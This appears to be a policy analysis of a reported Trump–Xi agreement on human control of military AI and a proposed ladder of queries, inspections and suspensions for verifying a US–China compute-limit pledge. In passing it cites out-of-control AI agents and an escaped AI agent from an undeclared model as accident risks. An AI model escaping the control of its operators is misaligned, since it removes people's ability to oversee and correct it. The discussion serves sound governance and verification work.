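Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account. In the passage quoted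 by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

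The understanding on military AI has no clear trigger. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Suppose a Chinese officer approves a mission and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. Beijing could say the officer's approval was enough, and Washington could object that no human chose the targets.

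The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The channel is for accidents, unless that round changed its purpose. Before the September summit, Bessent gave out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples of the risks it might cover. In such cases, both governments gain if the one sending the warning shares what it knows. A suspected breach is different because the accuser needs information that only the accused has, and the accused may want to hide it.

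An American official could still use the channel to ask about a Chinese data centre. But the published terms include no duty to answer, no deadline and no inspection, and the two countries have not agreed on a training limit that a data centre could violate.

If the parties ever adopt a reciprocal AI commitment, they could expand their dialogue to cover it. The U.S.-Soviet commission in Geneva dealt with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as well as complaints about missiles. However, handling accident reports can interfere with handling complaints, and vice versa. If an escaped AI agent came from an undeclared model, a government that reported the accident would also be reporting its own breach. The parties could encourage such reports by promising a milder response to self-reported breaches.

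United Daily News reports that officials are preparing the dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Another risk is that officials who negotiate about chips and AI safety together might drop a well-founded complaint in exchange for a trade concession, or invent one to gain leverage.

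### A ladder of responses

A pledge could set out a series of steps, each of which requires more evidence than the last. The time limits here are illustrative.

| Step | When A may take it | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A sees an unexplained signal | A asks privately about a named site, and B must preserve its records | 3 days to answer |
| Inspection | B's answer leaves the signal unexplained, or B doesn't answer | Inspectors visit, and B halts the disputed work | 10 days |
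| Limited suspension | Inspectors confirm a breach, or B refuses to admit them | B gives up compute equal to its excess from its next run; if it refuses, A may exceed the limit by that amount | Until B complies, with a review every 30 days |
| Exit | The breach is too large to offset, or B keeps refusing inspectors | A gives notice and leaves | 30 days' notice |

B must preserve its records from the start because digital evidence can disappear faster than chemical traces. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one disk.

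Suppose B trained with 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁷. B could make up for this by keeping its next run below 8 × 10²⁶. This is better than letting A exceed the limit immediately, because it penalises B without creating another model above the limit. If B refuses to admit inspectors, nobody outside B knows the size of its excess, so the pledge would need to specify a fixed reduction for that case.

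### How long an inquiry can take

An inquiry can take so long that a cheat finishes training before the inquiry ends. The table shows how far B could get through a 10²⁷ FLOP run during an inquiry if nobody stops it, assuming the chip speed used earlier.

| Length of inquiry | 100,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3% | 10% | 35% |
| 30 days | 10% | 31% | Whole run |
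| 90 days | 31% | 93% | Three whole runs |

Except in cases of special urgency, the Vienna Convention gives other parties at least three months to object before a state may suspend a treaty. In that time, 300,000 chips could nearly complete the prohibited run. Algorithms would also improve. If they become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 36% in 90 days.

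Hurrying the inspectors is a poor solution because they will make more mistakes. If rushed inspectors confirm 15% of false alarms instead of 5%, the chance that A retaliates against an honest B within three years rises from 9% to 25%.

Halting the disputed work gives inspectors time to investigate without letting a cheat get ahead, but it can be expensive for an honest party. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips costs $48 million over ten days and $432 million over 90. B could reduce the loss by continuing any customer service that inspectors can confirm is inference. A halt also would not stop work at a second site that A hasn't found. A 90-day inquiry is therefore tolerable only if the suspected run stops and A has good reason to think it knows where B's other chips are.

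### Secrecy, stalling and vetoes

A could limit its query to a site and a date to protect its intelligence sources, though B may still guess how A got the information. A could conceal its suspicion better by using one of its routine inspections. Managed access can partly protect B's secrets, including customers' data and training methods. The parties could keep a complaint private during the inspection and publish only the finding. B could then correct a mistake quietly, and A's public would still learn whether the procedure had worked.

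B may also stall by using every day it is allowed. The ladder limits this by treating silence as permission to inspect. A can also abuse the procedure, by repeatedly filing weak complaints to halt B's computers. To limit this, the parties could allow each other only two halts a year. An honest A watching an honest B would seldom need more, because a false alarm rate of 16% per quarterly review averages out to less than one false alarm a year.

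Vetoes are the most serious problem for a pledge between two powers, because no neutral majority can overrule the accused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. A and B could adopt a version in which an inspection goes ahead unless both agree to cancel it. The Iran deal's snapback mechanism worked similarly.

Neither government is likely to let an outside body declare it guilty. Inspectors could instead report only the measured compute, and the pledge could specify which response each amount permits. B could still refuse to admit them. An honest government might do so to protect a military project at the same site, so a first refusal should lead to a limited suspension, not the end of the pledge.
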